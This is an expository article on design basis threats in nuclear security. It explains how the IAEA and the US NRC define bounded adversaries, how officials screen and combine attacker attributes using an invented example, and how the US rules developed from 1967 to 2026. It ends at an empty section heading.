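# Design basis threat in nuclear security and the assumption of a bounded adversary

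## What a design basis threat is

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers whom a nuclear plant's protection must defeat. It specifies how many there are, what skills and equipment they have, and what help they get from inside. A government authority writes it, and the plant's operator plans barriers, alarms, guard force and computer security to match. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, defines a DBT in its glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* by an adversary's "type, composition, and capabilities". Most member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have adopted its security guidance. The agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) adds that the adversaries may be outsiders or insiders, and that the same description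 is used both to design the protection and to evaluate it. A DBT resembles the design basis accident of safety engineering, which is a specified failure, such as a burst coolant pipe, that the plant must survive without a serious release of radiation.

### Sabotage and theft

A reactor keeps producing heat after it is switched off. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms in the fuel continue to decay. Their decay produces around 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat output just after shutdown and roughly half a per cent a day later. In a large reactor, half a per cent is still some fifteen megawatts, so water must carry heat away from the fuel long after shutdown. Without that water, the fuel overheats, melts and releases the radioactive material inside it.

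A containment, a steel and concrete structure around the reactor, should hold such a release in. But *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) cites the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 as proof that containments cannot block every release once cooling has failed for several hours or longer. A tsunami disabled the pumps and power supplies at Fukushima, and an attacker who disabled the same equipment could cause the same result without touching the reactor.

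Radiological sabotage is a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. Plants have spare pumps and backup power, so breaking one item is seldom enough to cause a release. Security planners therefore work with target sets, which are combinations of equipment and staff actions. An attacker who defeated everything in a set would cause serious fuel damage or a release.

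A thief has to reach nuclear material and then get away with it, while a saboteur has finished as soon as the equipment fails. US regulations contain a separate DBT for each. Fuel factories that handle weapons-usable uranium or plutonium must meet both, but power reactors need only meet the one for sabotage. The NRC argued in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied its current rule, that spent fuel is too bulky, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. It took a similar view of four test assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel at the Catawba plant, even though they contained plutonium. Each was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Less than 6 per cent of the fuel was plutonium, and a bomb-maker would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate extraction process.

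### Who does what

The state has overall responsibility and divides the work among its agencies. Intelligence services, police, armed forces, ministries and the nuclear regulator together produce a threat assessment, an evaluation of who might attack nuclear facilities and with what motives, intentions and abilities. The agency that the state puts in charge bases the DBT on this assessment. The regulator then passes the DBT to the operators and judges the security plan that each of them writes. Operators design and run the protection. They also have some influence on the DBT itself, since the IAEA advises them to tell the regulator, where the law provides for it, what a proposed DBT would cost and how it would affect operations and safety. In the United States, the NRC sets the DBT after consulting intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and also enforces it. American documents call the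 operators licensees.

A regulator can use a description of the threat in two ways. Under performance-based regulation, it gives the operator the DBT and an objective, and lets the operator decide how to meet them. One site may rely on heavy barriers, another on a larger guard force. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator keeps the threat information to itself, works out the necessary measures and orders every plant of a given class to adopt them. For prescriptive rules, the IAEA suggests a looser document, the representative threat statement, which officials prepare less rigorously and do not tailor to a particular site. The IAEA recommends that states consider a full DBT wherever sabotage could have severe radiological consequences, because it gives greater assurance that the protection is sufficient. A full DBT also requires more staff and expertise at both the regulator and the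 operator.

States can also combine the two, as the United States does. Operators of its power reactors must protect against the DBT and also follow many specific instructions, including a minimum of ten armed responders and a fixed level of outdoor lighting. The NRC discusses both examples in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). These instructions apply whatever anyone believes about the attackers, whereas a performance-based rule requires nothing specific until somebody decides whom the plant must defeat. An error in that decision therefore becomes an error in the design.

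### The public version and the secret one

Anyone can read the general version of the US DBT in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the heading *Purpose and scope*. It describes attackers who have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They can attack as a single group through one entry point or as several groups through multiple entry points. They carry hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. They travel by land or water and know enough to find critical equipment.

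They may also have the help of an insider, someone with authorised access who could commit or assist an attack. A passive insider only gives information. An active one might open doors, disable alarms or join in the violence. The regulation goes on to an internal threat in its own right, to vehicle bombs on land and on water, and finally to "a cyber attack", with no further detail. (Where attackers combine a cyber-attack with a physical one, the usual term is a blended attack.)

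This text does not specify the number of attackers or the size of the bomb, and "suitable weapons" could cover a wide range. The specifics are in adversary characteristics documents, which the NRC either classifies or restricts as Safeguards Information, a separate protected category, and shows only to cleared people who need them. Secrecy makes sense because attackers who knew how many people a plant had prepared for could bring a few more. The general version is public partly because it is the law that operators must obey. The NRC also accepted in 2007 that the public needs to know what types of attack the plants must withstand.

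The NRC can revise the secret documents without amending the regulation, provided the changes stay within the scope of the public wording. This lets it respond to new intelligence without a long public procedure, but people outside the system cannot check the limit or tell when it changes.

### The US rule since 1979

DBTs have been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency reviewed them, and on 29 April 2003 it ordered power reactors and the most sensitive fuel factories to defend against a stronger adversary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC described the new DBT as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to face under existing law. The orders meant larger guard forces, more patrols and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the buildings, and stricter screening of employees.

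Congress then required the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, to revise the DBT by formal rulemaking and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams and help from several employees at once. The final rule of March 2007 made the general content of the 2003 orders permanent regulation. It also added waterborne bombs, cyber attacks and attackers who operate as multiple groups.

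In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of the prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones while keeping protection against the DBT central. That rule was still a proposal in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule, on evidence for reactor licences, was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations to be finalised under the same executive order.

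### The bounded adversary

An operator has to have the DBT before it can design anything. The strength of a wall, the size of the guard force and the distance at which guards stop a truck all come out of calculations, and the attackers' tools, numbers and explosives go into them. The method therefore assumes a bounded adversary, an attacker whose abilities do not exceed a limit that officials have written down before the design begins. The assumption has four parts:

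1. Officials can list the attributes that make an attacker dangerous.
2. Each attribute has a maximum.
3. The maxima combine in a credible way.
4. Someone other than the operator deals with anything stronger.

The IAEA tells states to consider at least twenty kinds of attribute for each threat, including motive, persistence, number of people, weapons, transport, planning skill, funding, computer skills and the use of insiders. If a state omits an ability from its description of the threat, the plant will not be designed to resist it and will do so only by luck or through some measure intended for another purpose. The public US text, for example, included neither a waterborne bomb nor a cyber attack until 2007.

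The IAEA's model DBT is a table with a value to fill in for each attribute, such as the number of attackers, the type and quantity of explosives, and whether the attackers are willing to die. Each value serves as an upper limit, so the NRC refers to protection against threats "up to and including" the DBT. Limits work well for the number of attackers and the weight of explosives, where more is worse and a number can mark the cutoff, but they work poorly for skill. For computer expertise, the options include using commercial tools and developing new software tools, and choosing the second does not specify how good those tools might be.

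Even for weapons, the upper limit is less visible than it was. In 2007 the NRC changed "up to and including" to "including" in the clause on weapons, to give itself more freedom in defining their range. The public wording now gives examples of what attackers may carry, and any limit that exists is in the secret documents.

The requirement that the combination be credible limits the other two. The IAEA warns against joining the most extreme attributes of different adversaries, and asks for a set that could realistically occur together in one adversary. A DBT that combined the headcount of a militia with the technical skill of a foreign intelligence service might describe nobody who exists, yet plants would spend heavily to defend against it. The limit is reasonable for human groups because their strengths tend to trade off. A large force is harder to hide, and people with rare skills are probably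 harder to recruit for an attack they may not survive. It is less clear how far the limit holds for an attacker without those constraints.

The assumption allows for attackers stronger than the DBT. The NRC stated in 2007 that it does not intend its DBTs as worst cases, because there is "no theoretical limit" to conceivable attack scenarios. Its staff instead look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. Officials therefore choose the limit based on evidence about known groups, knowing that a worse attack is possible.

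They can do so because, under the last part of the assumption, threats stronger than the DBT are beyond the design basis and are mainly the state's responsibility, though the operator may still have to help. An official who sets the maximum at a certain number of attackers accepts that a larger group might come and leaves the job of stopping it chiefly to police or soldiers. This division of labour protects the public only if the police or soldiers can stop the attack before the fuel is damaged.

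## Turning threat information into a description of the attackers

The limits in a DBT come from a procedure with two stages: officials write the threat assessment, and then reduce it to a short description that engineers can design against. The IAEA set out both stages in its guide of 2021, and an invented case makes them easier to follow. Suppose that a country has a single power reactor, on the bank of a river, and that its security services know of four groups:

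- a separatist militia that attacks police posts with rifles and explosives, in parties of up to seven people who accept that they may die
- a gang that robs cash depots with cutting tools and the help of bribed employees
- a protest movement that can send thirty unarmed people over a fence
- a crew of three computer extortionists who write their own malicious software and have broken into factory control systems

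### Collecting and judging information

Officials first gather the available information about these groups and others like them. The IAEA suggests drawing on intelligence agencies, police, customs, the armed forces, Interpol, shipping companies, operators' incident reports and the press, and advises against depending on any single source. It also suggests looking at threats to other critical infrastructure for possible parallels. Nobody has attacked the invented reactor, so the raids on police posts and cash depots are the best evidence of what an armed group in that country can do.

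Analysts then judge how far to trust each report. They ask whether the source is trustworthy and has the technical expertise to report accurately. An honest informant inside the militia might still confuse one explosive with another. Agencies that supply intelligence should state how confident they are in it, and analysts should take this into account whenever they use the report. Rejecting a report can reopen a question that it seemed to answer, and collectors then have to gather more information.

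For each threat that remains, the analysts work through the IAEA's list of attributes, which fall into roughly four kinds:

- will: motive, persistence, dedication (including readiness to die) and intention, such as sabotage or theft
- resources: number of people, weapons, explosives, tools, transport, funding and local support
- skill: tactics, planning, practical skills such as engineering or demolition, computer skills, and the abilities that the group has already demonstrated
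- access: likely ways of reaching the target, influence over operations or staff, knowledge of the site, and use of insiders

Some of these attributes are broader than they sound. The number of people includes coordinators and supporters as well as those who carry out the attack. For explosives, the analysts consider how sophisticated the triggers are, and knowledge of the site includes its purchasing procedures. The IAEA accepts that data on some attributes will be missing. A blank beside the militia's funding means that the amount is unknown, though a hurried reader could think the militia is poor.

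The assessment describes attackers but not specific attack scenarios. Under a performance-based approach, the operator works those out later for its own buildings, in cooperation with the regulator.

### Abilities that nobody has demonstrated

The IAEA asks analysts to consider credible abilities even if no adversary has yet shown them, because intelligence has limits and threats change, and protection designed only for the threats known today might fail against later ones. A reactor may keep running for decades after an intelligence report about a group is out of date. The IAEA's examples include technological developments, attacks that patient adversaries prepare in several stages, and tampering with equipment or software before the supplier delivers it.

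This rule is hard to apply. The tests of credibility concern the source of a report, and an ability that nobody has demonstrated may have no source to question and no incident to examine. Analysts have to judge how an adversary's attributes might change. Two competent teams could disagree about whether the militia will be flying explosives over the fence in five years, and neither could settle the disagreement using existing reports or past incidents.

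### Screening by ability and then by motive

The second stage begins with a screening. Officials identify the targets where a malicious act could have radiological consequences that the state defines as unacceptable, and compare each adversary's abilities with what such an act would require. They may drop an adversary that could not carry it out. In the invented country, they drop the protest movement because its members can climb a fence but have neither the tools nor the knowledge to stop the cooling of the fuel.

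Officials may not drop the militia from the DBT just because the plant's guards would defeat it. They must judge what an adversary can do without counting existing protection, because the argument would otherwise be circular. Suppose a plant has a barrier that stops trucks, and officials therefore leave truck bombs out of the DBT. The operator would then have no duty to resist truck bombs and might remove the barrier to save money. The IAEA gives this example and calls the rule deliberately conservative.

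Officials then screen the remaining adversaries a second time, for motive and intention. They may drop a capable group that has neither. The gang is a plausible candidate because it wants cash, which it would not get by wrecking a reactor. The extortionists are harder to dismiss because, although they have never threatened a power plant, doing so would fit the way they make money.

The IAEA urges officials to be cautious about excluding a highly capable adversary solely because it seems to lack a motive. They should ask whether the motive they attribute to the group fits the consequences of such an attack, and whether their evidence is good enough. Building ability usually takes time and leaves traces, such as purchases and training, while a group can change its intentions quickly and in private. The IAEA suggests considering a full DBT even for sites where an attack would do less harm, if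 the assessment reveals a highly capable adversary whose intentions are unknown.

Officials should record why they dropped each adversary and reconsider the decision if new information undermines the reason. If the gang began to blackmail companies, for instance, the reason for dropping it would no longer apply.

### From several groups to one description

Officials next sort the remaining adversaries into types and compile the attributes of each type. They may use labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but the attributes define the type. Each type's combination of attributes must be credible, so officials cannot simply give a militia the software skills of a group of extortionists.

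The range of credible threats can change even if neither group improves. If the extortionists started selling their services, the militia could buy the skills it lacks. The rule about combinations is therefore in tension with the rule about undemonstrated abilities. Officials will miss the first such alliance if they accept only combinations they have already seen, but accepting every combination they can imagine would again produce an attacker with the most dangerous traits of every group.

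Officials then adjust the attributes for policy reasons. Caution usually leads them to raise the attributes, to allow for poor data, threats that may grow, or adversaries about whom they have little current intelligence. Cost may lead them to lower the attributes. In the invented case, officials increase the militia's party from seven to nine because they doubt they know of every raid.

These choices can matter as much as the intelligence. In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) compared the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, the three US agencies that protect nuclear assets. All three start from the same national intelligence estimates but arrive at different requirements, partly because they guard different assets, from power reactors to complete nuclear weapons. Kirkham and Kuperman did not think this justified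 the differences, because the government cannot reliably predict which facilities terrorists will choose or how the consequences would compare.

The last change is tailoring, in which officials fit the description to a site's location, design, working practices and any local threats. The invented reactor is on a river, so its attackers may come by boat. American practice differs here too. In the 2007 rulemaking, the NRC refused a request from a member of the public for a separate DBT at each plant. It wanted one DBT for all comparable facilities and left differences between sites to their security plans.

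The Department of Defense has local commands tailor its national threat assessment. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that local officials were reluctant to remove any threat on the national list. The people who wrote the local assessments had limited guidance and no training as intelligence analysts. The auditors worried that some bases were assuming too great a threat as a result.

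Before a state adopts its DBT, other agencies and affected parties should have a chance to comment on the draft. The agency that leads the work makes the final decision.

### The model table filled in

The table below follows the IAEA's model but omits its rows on insiders' jobs. The plant and all the values are invented, and the values are not estimates of a real DBT.

| Attribute | Armed group (invented values) | Unarmed group (invented values) |
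|---|---|---|
| Theft | No | No |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes |
| Number | 9 | 3 |
| Funding | Low | High |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Passive, non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth and force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Diversion; simultaneous attacks in smaller groups; knowledge of site layout | Knowledge of site layout |
| Willing to kill | Yes | No |
| Willing to die | Yes | No |
| Pathway | Road and water | None (works remotely) |
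| Weapons | Automatic weapons and side arms | Not applicable |
| Explosives | 20 kg, commercial | Not applicable |
| Tools | Hand tools and power tools | None |
| Technical skills | Explosive breaching; disabling communications lines | Operating facility equipment |
| Software tools | Standard | Malware and own tools |
| Computer expertise | Social engineering (tricking staff) | Developing new tools; process control |
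| Computer hardware | Mobile phones | Computers and routers |
| Can influence the supply chain | No | Yes |
| Persistence of computer attacks | None | Long-term and repeated |

The table reflects several earlier decisions. The nine attackers are the seven on record plus two added for caution, and the water route comes from tailoring. The militia and the extortionists have separate columns so that the militia is not credited with the extortionists' skills. The IAEA's model has no row for motive because the screening has already taken it into account.

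The table also contains no record of the excluded groups. The gang was good at bribing employees to help it actively, but the only insiders listed in the table are the militia's, who just pass on information. An engineer working only from the table would not know that anyone in the country had ever bribed a guard to open a door.

### The US text on outside attackers

The public American description, section 73.1 of the federal nuclear regulations, covers many of the same points in a few clauses. When the NRC revised the section in 2007, it printed the old wording alongside the new.

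The old text on sabotage began with an attack by "several persons", and the one on theft with an attack by "a small group". The NRC dropped both phrases as highly subjective. In their place it listed the ways in which the attackers must be able to operate:

- one group through one entry point
- several groups through several entry points
- a mixture of groups and individuals through several entry points
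- individuals through separate entry points

Operators have to prepare for attacks by a single group and by several groups. The NRC's draft rule had referred to "one or more teams", and critics objected that an operator could choose to prepare for only one team. They cited a 2005 case about the Catawba plant, in which a licensing board had identified the same kind of ambiguity. The NRC did not fully accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it changed the wording. A plan that can defeat one large group but not several small ones, or the reverse, no longer complies.

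Adding attacks by two or more teams extended the DBT for power reactors, since the old DBT for sabotage, unlike the one for theft, did not mention them. Kirkham and Kuperman recount a raid that used this tactic in November 2007, eight months after the NRC published the rule. Four gunmen spent 45 minutes inside South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear research centre while four other men tried to break in from the opposite side. The NRC pointed out, however, that attackers may do better in a single group, depending on how the guards are placed.

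The next clause describes the attackers. The old text already included their military training and dedication. In 2007 the NRC added that they are willing to kill or be killed and know enough to identify the equipment or locations they need. The NRC had assumed such commitment since its first DBTs, so the words about dying made an existing assumption public.

The only change to the weapons clause was the removal of the words "up to and". The equipment clause, which did not change, covers whatever the attackers can carry by hand, including explosives and incapacitating agents, which they may use to get in, damage the reactor or disable the security system. Armed responders must have gas masks because of the incapacitating agents.

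The description includes vehicles both as transport and as bombs. The old text specified a four-wheel-drive land vehicle for each purpose, so, read literally, it did not cover a bomb in an ordinary delivery van. Since 2007 the attackers may use any kind of land vehicle, or boats, to bring people and equipment close to the plant's vital areas, where the most important equipment is. They may also coordinate a vehicle bomb with an assault, for example by blowing a gap in a barrier just before the other attackers arrive. The description leaves out aircraft because the NRC regards active defence against them as a job for the military and other federal agencies.

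The NRC has withheld the technical basis for its choices, as well as the numbers and weapons details in the secret documents. The DBTs for sabotage and theft are now worded almost identically, and the public cannot see the guidance on how operators must apply them differently. The 2007 wording describes how attackers move and organise themselves more exactly than the old wording did, but it gives less information about how many there are.

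Some commenters accused the NRC of making rules in secret. The agency had shown drafts of the restricted documents to the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, all of which had clearance and a need to know. The NRC replied that those documents were only guidance, and that members of the public had commented on numbers, explosives and weapons without them. That is true, but people who asked for a larger attacking force could not know whether the secret figure already met their demand.

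### Evidence from past attacks

The NRC keeps the size of the attacking force secret but has explained how it arrived at the number. Its staff looked at the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared the results with earlier studies to find long-term trends. They also studied the few known attacks on protected facilities and the manuals that terrorists use to train for armed assaults.

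Such an analysis depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Several commenters wanted the DBT to include about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC answered that the government's terrorism report for that year described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four coordinated teams. The largest group is five people by the first method and 19 by the second.

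The choice of statistic also matters. If a hypothetical record contained 300 attacks with an average of four attackers each, one more attack by 19 people would raise the average by only 0.05 but make the maximum at least 19. Without the technical basis, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the NRC gave to the rare large attacks, which matter most for an upper limit.

Kirkham and Kuperman reviewed several major attacks and found that terrorists had mostly relied on familiar, fairly simple tools, such as rifles and homemade bombs. They warned against giving this pattern too much weight. The 2001 hijackers carried box cutters and mace and would have scored low for weapons and explosives on any list of attributes, but they turned airliners into far more powerful weapons.

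Gaps in intelligence can distort the description of attackers as much as a poor choice of precedents can. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the NRC assumed a relatively small number of attackers before 2001 because intelligence agencies generally believed they would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. The 19 hijackers of September 11 went undetected. Officials had counted an existing protection, the state's surveillance, when they judged how large an attack could be, which resembles the mistake that the IAEA forbids at the plant level.

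The screen for motive can fail in a similar way. Analysts have offered several reasons why terrorists might avoid nuclear plants, including easier targets, a higher risk of failure and uncertain political effects. But al Qaeda considered striking a reactor in its early plans for the 2001 attacks. Kirkham and Kuperman, citing the official commission on the attacks, note that the group dropped the idea because it wrongly believed that the airspace around the plants was restricted and that any attacking aircraft would be shot down.

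Al Qaeda left reactors off its final list of targets because of a factual error, which it could have corrected at any time. Somebody who knew only the list could have concluded that the group had no interest in reactors. The IAEA tells officials to ignore existing protection when they judge attackers' ability. But protection, real or imagined, also affects intention, so a group that leaves a plant alone because it looks well defended may seem to lack a motive.

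The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, made a similar complaint when he announced the 2026 proposed rule, saying that the agency's security regulations had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Nieh wanted to concentrate on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens, whereas Kirkham and Kuperman wanted stronger protection at many civilian sites. People who agree that the evidence is out of date can therefore still disagree about whether the next DBT should be more or less demanding.

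### The case for the method

Kirkham and Kuperman also cite other researchers' criticism that a DBT treats the threat as independent of the plant's defences, when attackers adapt to those defences. If an operator strengthens the main gate, a group that knows about the work may come by the river instead. Officials who derive the likely method of attack from history would then be preparing for an attack that their own precautions have made less likely.

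This objection is much stronger against methods the DBT omits than against routes and tactics it already includes. The US text requires operators to prepare for all of the listed modes, so attackers who switch from one entry point to several should still meet a defence designed for them. But the public text did not cover waterborne bombs until 2007, although two suicide bombers in a small boat had badly damaged the destroyer USS Cole in 2000.

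Some critics would replace the DBT with game theory, the mathematical study of choices by opponents who respond to each other. In their models, a terrorist compares possible attacks by their expected payoff, which depends on the chance of success, the consequences, and how much the terrorist values them. The defender then spends money wherever it will most reduce the expected payoff of the attacker's best option. Once a reactor is a poor choice for the attacker, adding guards there achieves less than adding them somewhere else.

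Kirkham and Kuperman doubted that this would work better in practice. All three factors are hard to estimate, and the last depends on the private values of people whom the state may not have identified. The models also typically assume that attackers know exactly how well each target is defended, but al Qaeda's mistake about the airspace shows that they don't always. Relaxing the assumption makes the advice less precise. Officials would also be reluctant to stop guarding against a known group merely because a model predicted that it would attack something else.

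Another proposal is to give more weight to how likely each attack is. Reactor safety engineers made a similar change when they added probability estimates to their analysis of worst-case accidents, and critics complain that security has lagged behind. But engineers can collect failure records for thousands of pumps and valves. Attacks on protected facilities are rare, and the attackers choose when and how to make them, so a probability calculated from past cases would share the weakness critics find in the DBT.

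A written description of the attackers also gives comparable plants under the same agency a common standard, provides a baseline for judging proposed changes to the protection, and can be checked against new information about real groups. Kirkham and Kuperman accepted that each of the main criticisms had some merit, but concluded that the DBT was not obviously less efficient than the alternatives. They argued that as long as the United States relies on DBTs, it should replace its agencies' differing versions with a single one for all facilities where an attack could be catastrophic, and that the government should supply any protection private operators could not.

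## Deciding which attackers the plant need not stop

Officials who write a DBT leave out some attackers on purpose. The invented militia might one day send forty people to the reactor, but by writing "9" in the table, officials have decided that the plant's guards need not be able to stop a group that large. The IAEA treats this as a separate decision, in which the state chooses the threat level above which it takes the main responsibility for protection itself.

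The IAEA has no formula for setting the level of the design basis threat and tells states to balance cost, the effect on operations and other considerations. When officials weigh caution against cost, they may compare the cost of protecting a reactor with that of protecting other things that could do similar harm, such as explosives or dangerous chemicals. They may also consider public confidence, the confidence of neighbouring states, and how the state and operators already divide security work.

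A country with a well-armed police unit ten minutes from its reactor can reasonably set a lower DBT than a country whose nearest unit is three hours away, even if the same militia threatens both. But an engineer reading the DBT then cannot tell whether the number of attackers in the table is the most the militia could send or the most the state is willing to make a private company fight.

### The enemy of the United States

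American officials set this kind of limit before they had a DBT. In 1966 a Florida power company applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He argued that the probability of an attack in 1967 did not matter, because the reactors were expected to run from 1970 to 2011.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC, did not let Siegel question witnesses about enemy attack. During the case, it turned its existing practice into a regulation, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), which was still in force in December 2025 as section 50.13 of the nuclear regulations. The rule does not require applicants for a reactor licence to provide measures specifically against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign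 government or other person".

In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against Siegel and accepted the Commission's three reasons. The Commission had argued that a civilian company could not accurately predict an enemy's attack or design a defence against it, that the military traditionally dealt with such attacks so that all citizens shared the burden, and that much of the relevant information was secret and unsuitable for public hearings. The judges thought that Congress had expected applicants to prove their plants secure against the applicants' own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", and that requiring them to prove a plant secure against foreign enemies throughout its working life would stifle civilian nuclear power.

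The court decided only that the Commission could leave the possibility of a bombing out of licensing. It did not find that the reactors would survive a bombing or that the air force would prevent one, and it did not answer Siegel's point about the reactors' long life.

The 1967 rule excludes attackers based on who they are, and its phrase "other person" could cover a terrorist with a rifle. The NRC later read the rule more narrowly. In 1994, after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, it added truck bombs to the DBT. The industry argued that section 50.13 exempted it from defending against them. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than defending against a missile.

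By 2007 the NRC had separated the limits of the DBT from the question of whether an attacker is an enemy of the state. It explained that the DBT does not depend on the attackers' identity, sponsors or nationality. An attack is beyond the DBT if a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against it. On this view, the DBT can include a foreign agent with a rifle but not an American extremist flying an airliner.

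The reasonable-expectation test is easier to apply than a test of identity, since guards under fire cannot check who sent their attackers. But it bases the upper limit on the defenders' abilities. The NRC acknowledged this when it said that better equipment for private guards could justify a stronger DBT in future. The limit could therefore rise or stay the same regardless of whether terrorist groups had become more dangerous.

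### How the NRC settled the 2003 threat

The NRC strengthened its DBT in April 2003 without a written definition of "reasonable". The Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed the staff and three of the commissioners and read the voting records. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) is the fullest public account of how an agency chose its limit.

The NRC's threat analysts began with intelligence and set aside any weapon that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining weapon, they asked who had used it, how often, in what sort of country and how well protected the targets were. In January 2003 they sent a draft DBT to plant owners, the Nuclear Energy Institute, other federal agencies and the affected states. They asked the industry what a private force could reasonably resist and how much that would cost.

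The institute objected to the size of the truck bomb, arguing that so large a bomb was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some sites lacked the land to keep it at a safe distance. The analysts reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed, which was still larger than in the old DBT, and the commissioners agreed. The analysts said they did so because terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft and including one would not be reasonable or practical.

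The institute also objected to several weapons. One would have made the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. Another would have cost between $1 million and $7 million per site to defend against, and up to $2 million a year after that. The analysts removed a number of these weapons but kept one that had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and another that the analysts had recommended. They also reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry but accepted the analysts' figure for the number of attackers.

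Some sites' lack of land had no bearing on how large a bomb terrorists could build. One commissioner preferred to put a larger bomb in the DBT and exempt the sites that could not defend against it. That would have separated the estimate of the threat from the decision about what to require of plants, and given the NRC a list of plants with known gaps in their defenses. The majority instead chose a smaller bomb for all plants, which left the NRC without such a list.

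GAO judged the process generally logical and well defined, and found that most of the final DBT matched the analysts' original advice. It mainly criticised the consultation for creating the appearance that the NRC had made changes to suit the industry. The analysts had adopted the industry's suggestions although the intelligence had not changed. GAO also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria. One commissioner had called the two deleted weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that terrorists were increasingly likely to use them but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope.

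Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, told Congress that the audit described inappropriate influence by the industry (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). GAO itself wrote only of the appearance and possibility of such influence, and NRC officials maintained that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The timing supports the suspicion of influence but does not show what persuaded the analysts.

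The NRC answered that it had deliberately consulted the industry during its analysis because speed was important after the attacks of 2001. It had since gone back to finishing the analysis before consulting the industry. It refused to write detailed criteria, saying they could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and argued that the commissioners had explained their reasons well enough in the voting records. GAO replied that different commissioners had relied on different factors in those records, such as cost or practicality, and that the memorandum recording the decision included no reason for removing the two weapons.

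The Department of Energy's DBT suggests how the test of reasonableness changed the NRC's. The department also protects sites where sabotage could release radiation, and it worked from similar intelligence. Its DBT for those sites includes several weapons that the NRC left out. The NRC's analysts had considered some of them and dropped them while drafting. Adding such weapons would have forced power plants to take substantial extra measures.

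### Twelve factors and the airliner

The NRC had imposed the 2003 DBT by order, without asking for public comment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group concerned with nuclear safety, sued on the ground that this was unlawful. The case lapsed when the NRC agreed to make a regulation by the normal procedure. Congress, in the meantime, had given it twelve factors to consider:

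1. the events of 11 September 2001
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
3. attacks by several coordinated teams with many members
4. help from several employees
5. suicide attacks
6. attacks by water and by air
7. large explosive devices and other modern weapons
8. attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant
9. fires, especially long ones
10. attacks by large coordinated teams on shipments of spent fuel
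11. emergency planning around the plants
12. theft of nuclear material

The NRC noted that the law required it to consider these factors but not to adopt them. It included several in the new rule but left out fires, because a fire is a result of an attack rather than a characteristic of the attacker. It dealt with shipments and emergency planning through separate orders and programmes.

The NRC refused to add attacks from the air to the design basis threat. About 820 of the 919 public comments asked for "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from the important buildings and break up an approaching aircraft. The NRC said that shooting down an airliner takes military weapons. A power company would also need time to confirm that the aircraft was hostile and to get permission to fire, and a missile or falling wreckage could hurt people nearby.

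The NRC relied on two other kinds of protection. Other agencies were to guard the airspace and prevent hijackings through reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and passenger checks. Operators had been under orders since February 2002 to prepare for the loss of large parts of a plant to fire or explosion, and to have ways of keeping the fuel cool afterwards. After engineering studies of a limited number of plants, the NRC concluded that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and cause a release that would affect public health. It therefore considered the shields unnecessary.

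Several people who commented on the draft argued that if a company could not defend against an air attack, the government should take over the guarding. The NRC replied that it had no power to order this, and that soldiers or federal guards would create a second chain of command inside the plant. Others asked the NRC to state exactly where the operator's duty ended and the government's began. The NRC thought a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable". It wanted guards, police and federal forces to plan together, and it expected guards facing attackers stronger than those in the DBT to keep fighting, though with gradually decreasing effect.

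Joint planning makes sense because it keeps police from waiting outside while officials decide who is responsible for responding. But without a stated boundary between the attacks the operator must stop and those left to others, it is hard to check that someone is responsible for every serious threat. A sheriff might assume that the guards can hold off a dozen attackers when the operator has prepared for fewer.

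The IAEA allows cost to lower the assumed threat, but American courts have held since 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what counts as adequate protection. The NRC said that it had obeyed this rule in 2007, and that its test reflected threat assessments, experience and the legal limits on guards' weapons. It added that it could consider the relative cost of different methods in its implementation guidance, including the restricted documents that contain the details. But it is hard to keep cost out of a judgement about what is reasonable to ask of a company. One commissioner had told GAO that he favoured including a particular weapon in the 2003 DBT because he thought the defence against it was affordable.

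### Public Citizen v. NRC

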